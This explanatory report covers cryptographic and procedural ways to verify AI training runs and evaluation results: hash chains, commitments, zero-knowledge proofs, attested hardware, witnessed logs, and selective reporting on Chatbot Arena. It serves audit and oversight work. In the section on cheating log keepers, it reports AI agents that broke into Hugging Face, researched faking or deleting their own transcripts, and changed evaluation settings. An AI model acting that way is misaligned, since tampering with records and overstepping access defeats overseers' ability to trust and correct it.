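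Su and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the rules of a check and keeps changes to the training small enough to pass it. The attacker could alter chosen predictions while barely changing the model's overall test scores. The attack got past proof of learning, the memory test for training data and a third method in at least one setting each, but it never got past Su and colleagues' own check. That is encouraging, but the inventors of a check are not the people most likely to find its weaknesses, and the earlier methods also looked sound until other researchers attacked them.

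### Results from 2026

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) report the most ambitious recent test, on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. During training, their system adds a signed entry to a hash chain for every update and repeats about 1 per cent of the updates to check them. An auditor can later verify the chain without doing any training.

After each update, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors and stores the result, a fingerprint much smaller than a full snapshot. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to affect many weights at once, so a small, targeted change between updates is hard to hide. The released model's fingerprint must also match the chain.

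Liu and Sharma report that added, removed or substituted data is almost certain to be detected in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to corrupt a model. At the 1 per cent rate, someone who falsified 300 updates would escape the repeated checks about 5 per cent of the time, and someone who falsified only 10 would escape about 90 per cent of the time.

| | Models tested | Cost | Main weakness |
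|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Mainly a language model with 124 million weights | 1.3% of the training computation, before any recomputation | Misses small additions of data |
| Su and colleagues | Fine-tuning of language and image models | 14.3% more computation | Covers only changes that show up in the gradients |
| Liu and Sharma | Language models with up to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Depends on a protected program on the developer's computer |
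| Nguyen and colleagues | Three small models with up to 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining | Not tested against forgers who aim to pass recomputation |

The computing overheads are not directly comparable, because some fall on the developer and others on the auditor. Nguyen and colleagues' method takes more computation than retraining because the verifier trains her own reference model. The recomputation itself took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

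The weakness in Liu and Sharma's system matters most when the developer is the suspect, because the program that signs the entries runs on the developer's computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, change or imitate this program, which they protect by making its code very hard to understand. That may be enough for academic leaderboards, one of their intended uses, but a large company would have far more money and skill to use in breaking the protection. None of these four methods has been tested on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

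### Mathematical proof instead of recomputation

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the protected program and the recomputation. It lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about data is true without showing her the data. In principle, the developer could prove that it carried out every update correctly on the data and weights it had committed to, so there would be no need to choose segments at random.

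Proving training requires a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that it is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training takes far longer and often involves randomness, and each step depends on the last. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, which they consider too slow to be practical.

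Some researchers therefore prove less about a training run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every update from proofs of a single property of the training, such as the finished model's performance on inputs an auditor has chosen. The computation needed to prove that performance does not grow with the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes this approach for language models, proving that hidden weights matching a published commitment achieve a claimed score on a stated set of texts. A valid proof rules out a false score for those weights. But other training data could have led to the same score, so an auditor who wants to know which data the model was trained on would still have to recompute parts of the run.

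## Sealing evaluation questions, answers and results

Testing a model takes far less computation than training it but involves more secrets. If the questions leak before the test, the developer can train the model on them. If an examiner writes the answer key after seeing the model's answers, the developer has reason to doubt the marking. Each side may therefore want to use a commitment, which lets them fix a text now and reveal it later.

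### Hiding and binding

A good commitment has two properties:

- *Hiding*: nobody can work out the statement from the published value before its author reveals it.
- *Binding*: the author cannot later reveal a different statement that fits the same value.

In 1610, Galileo wanted to hide a discovery but be able to prove later that he had made it, so he announced it as a string of 37 scrambled letters. Unscrambled, they formed a Latin sentence about the highest planet, Saturn, which he thought had three bodies because his telescope was too weak to show the rings clearly. Johannes Kepler rearranged the same letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars. The scramble hid the discovery well enough, but it did not bind Galileo to it, because he could have claimed either sentence.

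A hash binds its author far more tightly, but it doesn't always hide the statement. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of "The model refused 990 of 1,000 requests". A rival who guesses the wording has only 1,001 numbers to try, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second. An auditor could use the same method to recover a lost percentage from a log, but here it reveals the result the developer meant to hide.

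The developer can prevent this by adding a random value before hashing:

c = H(r || m)

Here m is the statement, r is the random value and c is the hash that the developer publishes. To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and r, and anyone can then recompute c. If r is 32 random bytes, the rival has 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r to try for each number. CommitProof, a commercial service that stores commitments on a blockchain, adds a 16-character random string to prevent such guessing.

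The developer has to fix the length of the random value r in advance. Otherwise, if the statement is only a number, an r that ends in 9, followed by "90", gives the same hash as that r without its final 9, followed by "990", and the developer could reveal whichever number suited it. Each statement also needs its own r, because revealing a shared one would let a rival guess the statements that are still hidden. A developer that loses r can no longer prove what it committed to.

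A commitment resembles a locked letter more closely than a hash chain does. The author closes it at one time, someone opens it later, and the contents are supposed to stay private in between. A hash chain is never opened in this way, and anyone with access may be able to read its records all along. But unlike the recipient of a letter, who can tear it open at any time, the holder of a commitment has only a hash and depends on the author to supply the text, and an author who dislikes the outcome can withhold it.

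An auditor could also publish a commitment to her test questions before the developer finishes the model, then reveal the questions after the test. The developer could then check that she had not picked them to suit the result she wanted.

### First Proof's encrypted answers

On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians set AI systems ten research questions and posted their answers in encrypted form. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each question came from an author's own research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which the author had not posted online. Anyone could try the questions with an AI system. Scientific American reported beforehand that the answers would be decrypted just before midnight on 13 February. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called this a revival of an archaic practice from the era of Gauss, though Galileo's letters show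 that the idea is older.

Anyone who saved the encrypted answers on 5 February and opened them on 13 February had good evidence of what the authors had written before outsiders sent in their attempts. This mattered because the AI answers were occasionally better. Tamara Kolda, who set question 10, found that the best AI solution needed less computation than her own, and she plans to borrow from it. Without the encrypted file, a sceptic could have suspected her or any other author of improving an answer later. But the protection began only on 5 February, so it cannot rule out borrowing from the team's own trials of the questions on two AI systems on 4 and 5 February.

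Nor could the encryption show that the answers were new, since it does nothing about other copies of the same ideas:

- The author of question 1, Martin Hairer, had posted a short sketch of the proof on his homepage some time earlier.
- Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with colleagues in 2024.
- The main idea of the AI solution to question 10 was already in a paper that Kolda found with a simple search.

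Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the team's own trials, the AI systems answered only questions 9 and 10 correctly. Earlier work existed for both questions, which makes it hard to separate mathematical ability from skill at searching. The questions may also have leaked slightly, because Google kept the chat data for three days and OpenAI for 30 days, even though the team had switched off sharing for training.

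The least certain part was how the outside entrants had produced their answers, which sealing the answer key could not show. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked for fuller proofs after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. The company thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, and was no longer confident in a sixth. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

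### Why encryption may not bind

Encryption hides a text but doesn't always commit its author to it. A simple example is a cipher that shifts each letter of a message by the matching letter of an equally long key, where A means no shift, B means one place and so on. With the key DRM, the message YES becomes BVE. Someone who has published BVE can later release either DRM, which turns it back into YES, or OVG, which turns it into NAY. Some key turns BVE into any given three-letter word, so publishing BVE commits its author only to the message's length.

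Modern ciphers encrypt a long text with a short key, so an examiner cannot feasibly wait for the AI's answers and then find a key that turns the old file into a better proof. But an examiner who prepares in advance may still be able to cheat. In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues built a file, encrypted with the widely used AES-GCM method, that opened as one picture with one key and as a different picture with another. A dishonest examiner could similarly seal two answers in one file and later release the key to whichever looked better.

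This worry is remote for ten long proofs by well-known mathematicians, but it would be more serious for a company that encrypts a one-line test result. Publishing a commitment to the plain text alongside the encrypted file removes the doubt, whichever cipher the author uses. Ramanujan Machine, which runs another mathematics challenge, lists a SHA-256 hash and a submission time for each entry, and credits solutions to open problems in order of submission.

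To guard against human help, First Proof's organisers took over the testing of AI systems in the second round. Each team handed over a complete program, which the organisers ran on rented computers under their own account. The program received ten new problems in a single file and had 24 hours to return its answers without further contact. The organisers then published the answers, logs and referees' reports. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) rates the systems' independence as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

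First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) repeated this approach in October. It reports that the best system solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. These results are much better evidence of what AI can do alone than the February entries, because the organisers controlled the runs.

### Anthropic's ledger of 7,349 hashes

Anthropic uses commitments on a larger scale for security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Publishing a flaw immediately would help attackers, so the company first gives the software's maintainers time to fix it. In the meantime, Anthropic (2026) lists a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November 2026 the list had 7,349 entries. Each entry commits Anthropic to a claim about what a model found and, usually, the model's severity rating, though these are not test scores.

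To make a hash, Anthropic writes the details of the finding to a file with a strict layout, called a canonical record. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies that the fields appear in sorted order with no spaces between them, so that two people with the same details get the same file. The fields include the project, the time of discovery, a description, the steps for reproducing the flaw, and severity ratings from Claude and an outside security firm. Another field holds the SHA-256 hash of the program or file that demonstrates the flaw, which commits Anthropic to the demonstration without putting it in the record. Anthropic then hashes the file with SHA-3-512, a newer function that produces 512 bits.

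The public sees more of each finding as time passes:

1. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date.
2. Once Anthropic has sent its report, the ledger adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw and publishes the full record.

At the third stage, anyone can check the published record, including Claude's original severity rating, against the hash in the ledger. This check is the strongest part of the system. If the security firm later changes its own rating, the page shows the new rating next to the sealed one. But some fields may be empty because Anthropic did not know the value or chose not to commit to it, and the hash does not constrain what the company later publishes about those details.

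The fields that Anthropic lists do not include a random value, so the secrecy of a finding depends on how hard its record is to guess. A full record is probably hard enough, because a rival would have to reproduce the description and the instructions character by character and would also need the hash of the demonstration. A record with many empty fields would be easier to guess. Adding 32 random bytes to every record would make guessing impractical and take little extra work.

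The dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date on which it computed the hash or first listed it. An entry dated in March therefore doesn't prove that the hash existed in March. The earliest copy of the ledger that an outsider saved with that hash in it shows by what date the hash existed. Anthropic could give the dates independent support by having an outside service time-stamp each hash on the day it is computed.

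Anthropic states that it never removes hashes from the ledger, but the ledger's design doesn't prevent it from doing so. Each hash covers a single finding, so deleting one would leave all the others valid, unlike in a hash chain. An outsider could discover a deletion only by comparing the ledger with an older copy. This doesn't suggest that Anthropic has removed anything.

Anthropic may withdraw an entry because it has retracted the finding, because someone else already knew of the flaw, or because it has edited the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry. The old hash and date stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before the reveal, outsiders never learn what the hash covered. In a few circumstances Anthropic takes down a published record, and then only people who saved it can still check it.

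A visible list of withdrawals is much better than silent deletion, and Anthropic is open about its corrections. In November it explained that three of its totals had fallen mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. But of the 37,966 candidate flaws Claude had generated by then, more than 30,000 had no entry in the ledger.

### Signed logs of evaluations

A software maintainer who doubts one of Anthropic's findings can try to reproduce the flaw, but outsiders can rarely repeat a safety test because they lack the model's weights and often the questions. A sealed score of 990 out of 1,000 is worth little unless something ties it to a particular model and test.

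The simplest link is a signed evaluation log. Whoever runs the test puts the following into one record and signs it:

- the hash of the model's weights, so that the developer cannot attribute the score to another version
- commitments to the questions and the scoring rule, so that nobody can drop the hardest questions afterwards
- the settings, including any standing instructions to the model, the tools it could use and the source of any randomness
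- every answer, so that someone else can mark the test again
- the score

The signature shows who vouches for the record, and its value depends on that person. A developer that signs its own log gives the auditor only its own account, sealed against later changes. An independent examiner's signature is better evidence, but she can hash the weights only if she has them. In its third round, First Proof reached most models through the companies' online services, so the examiner had to trust that each company was running the model it had named. The exception was Kimi K3, whose weights are public. The team that entered it ran its own copy, so an examiner could have hashed those weights.

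### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof can tie a score to hidden weights without an examiner who sees them. Tobin South and colleagues described how to do this in 2024:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on a public set of questions and computes a proof that the committed weights produced each answer.
3. It combines the proofs and the score into a certificate that anyone can check without seeing the weights.
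4. A customer can later ask for a proof that an answer came from weights with the same commitment.

The last step would catch a developer that tested one model and sold another. South and colleagues showed that the method worked on several kinds of neural network, but these were tiny compared with commercial language models.

Model size has since grown quickly. *Sable* (2026) proves that a language model processed a text exactly as its weights require. One of the models it covers, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30.5 billion weights but uses only about a tenth of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Proving a text of 4,096 tokens takes 84.7 seconds, 41 times as long as the model takes to read it. Proving four such texts together takes only 181.9 seconds, because they share much of the work on the weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 texts of this length, each containing a question and its answer,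 would take nearly 13 hours.

This is slow but practical for an important safety test. Larger models are harder. *Sable* compares itself with FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that handles a model of about 400 billion weights. FlashProve takes 2,324 seconds (about 39 minutes) to commit to the model, which it does only once. Each proof then checks one token for each of 24 prompts, but an answer may contain hundreds of tokens.

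*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work by proving only part of the computation. The computer that runs the model first commits to the intermediate values that pass between successive chunks of the model, and then must prove a random sample of the chunks. The paper covers models from GPT-2 up to one with 70 billion weights, though it reports proofs of every chunk only for a much smaller model, TinyLlama. It also packs several questions into one proof, with a rule that stops the model from using one question to answer another. This suits evaluations with many short questions, because most of the proving work comes from the weights. Doubling the length of the text changed the proving time by only 4.4 per cent.

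An auditor could also sample whole answers, much as she would segments of a training run. Suppose the model refused 930 of 1,000 requests and the developer invented 60 more refusals to reach 990. If the auditor picks 49 answers at random after the developer has committed to all 1,000, she has at least a 95 per cent chance of picking an invented one, for which no valid proof exists. At *Sable*'s speed for single texts, 49 proofs would take about 70 minutes.

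Some gaps remain even if every proof is valid. Models often choose their words partly at random, and a developer that controls the randomness can repeat a question until the model refuses. To prevent this, the auditor can supply the random numbers or require the model to always pick the most likely next token. Someone also has to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal, and if another AI model does this, the developer has to prove that model's computation as well. Finally, a proof about one run doesn't show how many other runs the developer withheld.

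### Audits inside protected hardware

Attested hardware avoids the cost of mathematical proofs. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, proposes running the whole test inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens there. In outline, such an audit works like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program.
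2. The chip loads the program and signs a statement of which program it is running.
3. Both parties check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the test and computes the score.
5. The chip's signature ties together the program, the two hashes and the score.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. Hiding the questions is an advantage over the method that South and colleagues proposed, in which they are public and a developer could train on them. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose smallest version has eight billion weights. They could use a model of this size in 2025 because the computer only has to run it, not prove each step.

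In exchange, the auditor has to trust the chip, even though the developer may have the machine in its own building. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the signing keys from a modern Intel system by reading the traffic between the processor and its memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A developer that did this could produce a valid signature for any score.

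It would therefore be safer to run the test on a machine in a building the developer doesn't control. The auditor could also ask for mathematical proofs that the model gave a few dozen of the answers, chosen at random after the chip has signed the results. A developer with a stolen key could forge the chip's signature but could not produce valid proofs for answers the model never gave.

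## When the keeper of the log is the one who cheats

Henri III only had to worry about the people who carried Mary's letter, whereas an auditor also has to suspect the developer that writes the log. An employee whose bonus depends on a release date may also gain from a false record, and so may an AI agent that the developer has working on its own tests.

A company has good reason to guard against its employees and agents, and it can keep the logging program out of their reach. In Zhang's design, a separate program checks each action an agent submits against the agent's permissions and records it, and the agent cannot alter entries already in the log. Evidence suggests that agents would interfere with their records if they could. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident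 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed a scoring program would check them. OpenAI has also reported that, in the same month, agents ran commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings.

When the company itself is cheating, its internal controls are no help, because the people who run them work for the company.

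### Four frauds and a valid chain

A dishonest log keeper has four main options:

- *A false entry*: the model refused 930 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the developer records 990.
- *An omitted entry*: the developer runs a test five times and records one result.
- *A backdated entry*: a manager approves a release on Friday and records the approval as Monday's.
- *A split view*: the developer shows one history to its auditor and another to a regulator.

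None of these has to break the hash chain.

| Fraud | Does a valid chain reveal it? | Does a log head saved by an outsider reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | No | No |
| Omitted entry | No | Only if the keeper removed the entry after the outsider saved the head |
| Backdated entry | Not if the keeper rebuilt the chain | Yes, if the outsider saved the head between the false date and the real one |
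| Split view | No | Only if readers of the two histories compare heads |

A developer can chain a false entry as easily as a true one. To expose it, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as a rerun of the test, a proof of the computation or a witness to the test. The log does make the false entry permanent, though, so if the true figure of 930 is discovered later, the developer can't deny recording 990.

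Backdating is easier to catch. If the manager adds his approval at the end of the log with Monday's date, it comes after Thursday's entries, and anyone reading the dates in order will notice. If he inserts it among Monday's entries and recomputes the chain, the chain no longer matches the heads that outsiders saved on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. This works only if no head has left the company since Monday. Publishing heads often leaves little room for backdating, but a company can publish them late on purpose. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, note that someone outside has to watch for this.

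Their system logs the actions of AI agents, and they tested it by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. With only a hash chain, the verifier caught every change of order and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed those made to the last event, which had no later entry to check against. It caught none of the split views. When the system also published its log heads on a blockchain, the verifier caught everything. For split views, this result shows only that the tampering can be detected if somebody compares the second history with the published heads of the first, because the test made that comparison itself.

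### Five runs and one reported pass

Omission is harder to deal with because the log can be true in every word. Suppose a model passes a safety test 30 per cent of the time, because it chooses its words partly at random and the test has a strict pass mark. If the developer runs the test *n* times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

The chance of at least one successful run is 30 per cent with one attempt, 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵) with five, and 97 per cent with ten. The developer then logs only one successful run. Its answers really did come from the stated model, so even a zero-knowledge proof of that run would be valid.

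The auditor learns almost nothing from a reported pass when developers repeat the test and report only a pass. Suppose she wants to tell this model from a better one that passes 90 per cent of the time. If each developer runs the test once, the better model is three times as likely to produce a pass. If each runs it up to five times in this way, the chance of a reported pass is 83 per cent for this model and almost 100 per cent for the better one, so the better model is only 1.2 times as likely to yield one.

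If she had seen all five results, she could easily have told the models apart, because the missing entries contained most of the evidence. The weaker model has a 36 per cent chance of passing exactly once in five runs, and the better model has a 0.045 per cent chance, so the weaker model is 800 times as likely to produce one pass and four failures.

Some runs go unreported for honest reasons, such as when a program crashes or an engineer restarts a test that had the wrong settings. But the developer decides which failures count as technical, and it usually knows the score when it decides.

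### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

There is good evidence that AI developers test many versions of a model and publish selectively, though it comes from a public ranking, not from safety tests. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and scores the models from the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

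To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. A developer that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without a better model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

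If those margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Differences between real versions increase the gain, but it isn't clear by how much. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate the gain and reported about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same spread of versions. The team also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the study shows that Meta had many chances to choose, but not how much it gained.

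Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and had complained about their treatment. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the simulations when the paper came out. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could try them, and Ion Stoica, one of its founders, said the paper contained inaccuracies. Choosing the best of several versions is ordinary engineering, and the chosen version may really be better, but its winning score is still partly luck, and the published ranking did not show how many versions it had beaten.

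Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena could address its own objection with a more limited disclosure, publishing the number of versions each company had tested and a commitment to each score, then revealing the scores later.

The case also shows that an independent examiner is not enough. Chatbot Arena ran the comparisons itself and could have counted every version, but its rules let companies withdraw results, which misled readers.

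### Making a missing run visible

One remedy is to register each run before it starts:

1. The developer logs the hash of the weights, the version of the test, the settings and the pass mark.
2. An outside party countersigns the new log head.
3. The examiner releases the questions only after she sees the countersignature.
4. The developer logs the answers as the model gives them, then the result or a reason for stopping.

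If a registered run has no result, the gap is visible and the developer has to explain it. Logging the answers as they arrive matters because a developer could otherwise watch a run go badly, stop it halfway and blame a crash.

Step 3 matters most. If the questions are public, the developer can run the whole test privately with different random seeds until one produces a pass, and register only that run. If the examiner holds the questions and supplies the random numbers, private rehearsals on similar questions can still help the developer choose its best version, but the registered run is a fresh attempt, so a model with a 30 per cent chance of passing still has a 30 per cent chance.

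Numbering the entries also helps. Zhang requires the numbers to run without gaps, so a log that jumps from 41 to 43 is missing an entry. But a run that never reaches the log gets no number and leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects the events it receives but cannot guarantee that it receives them all. Numbers are more useful if the examiner issues them, one for each copy of the questions she releases, because she can then compare her own count with the log.

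An auditor can also compare the log with the amount of computing the developer used. Zhang's log records a charge for each action, in units tied to hardware capacity, and similar figures for an AI company could come from its job scheduler or its cloud provider's bills. If the logged runs account for only 70 per cent of the computing, the auditor can ask about the rest.

This works much better for training than for testing. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it is hard to hide in the accounts. A test with 1,000 questions and 1,000-token answers produces only a million tokens, which a company whose models produced a trillion tokens a day for customers would generate in less than a tenth of a second. Four hidden test runs would not stand out from its ordinary traffic.

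Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a stronger remedy for the future. Agents could act only through a gateway inside protected hardware, and the chip would attest that the gateway was running the published logging program. An outsider could then check that nobody had switched the logging off. A developer could do the same for evaluations by allowing its most important models to run only through such a gateway. The developer would have to trust the hardware, and the auditor would need to know that no copy of the weights existed outside the gateway, which is much harder to establish.

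### Witnesses who compare log heads

Readers who check a log separately cannot detect a split view, in which the log's keeper shows them different histories. Suppose an auditor and a regulator each save the head of a developer's log on Monday. On Tuesday the developer adds a failed test to the history it shows the auditor and a successful one to the history it shows the regulator. Both histories extend Monday's log correctly, so each reader receives a valid consistency proof. They will discover the fraud only if they compare Tuesday's heads.

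Witnesses make this comparison routine. Each witness stores the last head it countersigned. When the developer presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. If the developer gives the auditor and the regulator conflicting records of Tuesday, an honest witness that has signed the auditor's version will refuse to sign the regulator's. The auditor and the regulator don't need to know about each other, as long as both reject heads that lack enough signatures.

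How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Say there are *n* witnesses and a reader requires *k* signatures. To support two conflicting heads, the developer needs 2*k* signatures in all. An honest witness will provide only one and a dishonest witness can provide two, so the developer needs at least

2*k* − *n*

dishonest witnesses. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. If readers require four signatures, the developer has to corrupt three. The stricter rule has a cost, since the log cannot produce an acceptable head while two witnesses are offline.

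The witnesses see only hashes and short proofs, so they can do their job without learning any trade secrets. For the same reason, they cannot tell whether an entry is true or whether the developer left something out. They also cannot stop a developer from running two logs under different names, each with its own signatures, so everyone has to know in advance which log is official.

### Publishing heads on a blockchain

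Anchoring means publishing log heads somewhere that the keeper cannot change, as Surety does in the *New York Times*. Anyone can then compare heads without finding the other readers. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor theirs on a public blockchain. Their system groups events into batches and publishes a 32-byte head for each, with a pointer to the previous head. If two heads are published for the same place in the sequence, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of cheating.

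The cost depends on the blockchain and the batch size. The figures below are for 100,000 events at one event per second, and are based on measured processing requirements and assumed prices.

| Events per batch | Time before a head is published | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
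| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The middle column also shows roughly how long a cheat has to rewrite an entry before a published head commits the log to it. For test results, even ten seconds might be too long if a program could read the score and alter it automatically, so the model's answers should go into the log before anyone scores them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the blockchain with other ways of anchoring a log, including a shared transparency log and a time-stamping authority. They think the alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when both sides can agree in advance whom to trust, and that a blockchain is worth using when they can't. An American developer and the auditor it has hired can surely agree on a few witnesses. A blockchain would be more useful between companies or governments that distrust each other's institutions.

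### Withholding an entry without hiding it

A developer may have good reasons to keep part of a log secret, and a Merkle tree allows it to do so openly. Take the log of four refusal rates again, where a, b, c and d are the hashes of the records. To withhold record 3, the developer gives the auditor records 1, 2 and 4 and only the hash c for the third. She hashes the records she has, combines the results with c and gets the root. She then knows that there are four records, that the developer has withheld the third, and that it cannot later produce a different text for that record. The developer needs to add a random value to a short record such as "38%" before hashing it, or the auditor could guess the record from its hash.

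Bindschaedler and colleagues build this into their system. The log contains only a short record of each event, with its number, the time, the tool the agent used and a hash of the details. The system encrypts the details with a different key for each event and stores them elsewhere. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. However, the system derives the keys for each batch from a single batch key, so a court that obtained that key could read everything in the batch.

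METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why a visible gap is valuable. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had access to internal data, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

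Redactions are harder to see in some other reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact non-public information, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the kinds of material it had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

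Readers who cannot see what was left out of a record have to guess. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considered Anthropic's August report a moderately good sign "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

The public and private versions of a report can differ in important ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's comparison of the two versions of that August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk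 of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee has since asked to see the missing evidence. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee's letter of 27 November asked for the full text or an explanation of each redaction. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity for the redactions as a whole. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

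Suppose METR had published a hash of each piece of evidence it relied on, computed with a random value so that nobody could guess the contents. If Anthropic then gave the committee a confidential copy of the evidence, the MPs could use the hashes to check that it was exactly what METR had read. Without hashes, they would have to ask METR, which is easy enough now but may not be in ten years.

A hash would not replace METR's table, because it doesn't show what kind of evidence is missing or how much that evidence matters. But the table could reveal too much. METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information, and a competitor can learn how many experiments a company ran, and when, even from a list of blank entries.

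A developer can also cheat by withholding entries. Before a test, it could log two sealed predictions, one that its new model will pass and one that the model will fail, and afterward open only the correct one. An auditor can prevent this by insisting that someone eventually see every sealed entry, even if only a reader bound to secrecy.

### Clay envelopes, double tablets and indentures

The clay envelope that witnesses sealed around a Mesopotamian contract often carried a second copy of the text. The parties could consult this outer text at any time. If one accused the other of altering it, a judge could break the envelope and read the text inside. To change both texts, a cheat would have had to make a new envelope and get every witness to seal it.

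Roman contracts worked similarly. The scribe wrote the text on the waxed inner faces of two wooden boards, which the parties closed and tied with thread. Witnesses, often seven, sealed the thread, and a second copy of the text remained readable on the outside. But if the thread only went around the boards, a forger might slip it off and put it back without breaking the seals, much as a courier could slide the paper strip out of a letter from Louis XVI.

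Under Nero, probably in AD 61, Rome began requiring tablets to be pierced and the thread passed through the holes three times before anyone sealed it. The historian Suetonius reports this as a measure against forgers, and a later Roman legal handbook adds that tablets produced in any other form had no force. A forger had to cut the thread or break a seal to reach the inner text. The threading resembles a spiral lock, but it protected the inner text from alteration rather than keeping it secret, since anyone could already read the contract on the outside.

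Suetonius mentions two further rules, for wills. Witnesses were to see the first two leaves with only the name of the person making the will on them, so they could vouch for the document without learning who would inherit. A witness today can likewise countersign a log head without seeing the entries. The second rule barred anyone who wrote out another person's will from including a legacy to himself. It restricted the keeper of the record, and developers that test their own models do not yet face an equivalent rule.

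Medieval English scribes made indentures, which needed no seal to show that two copies belonged together. The scribe wrote the same agreement twice on one sheet of parchment, often with a word in large letters between the copies, and cut the sheet in two along a wavy or jagged line through the word. Each party took one half. If one party altered his copy, its text would no longer match the other, and if he forged a new copy, its edge would not fit.

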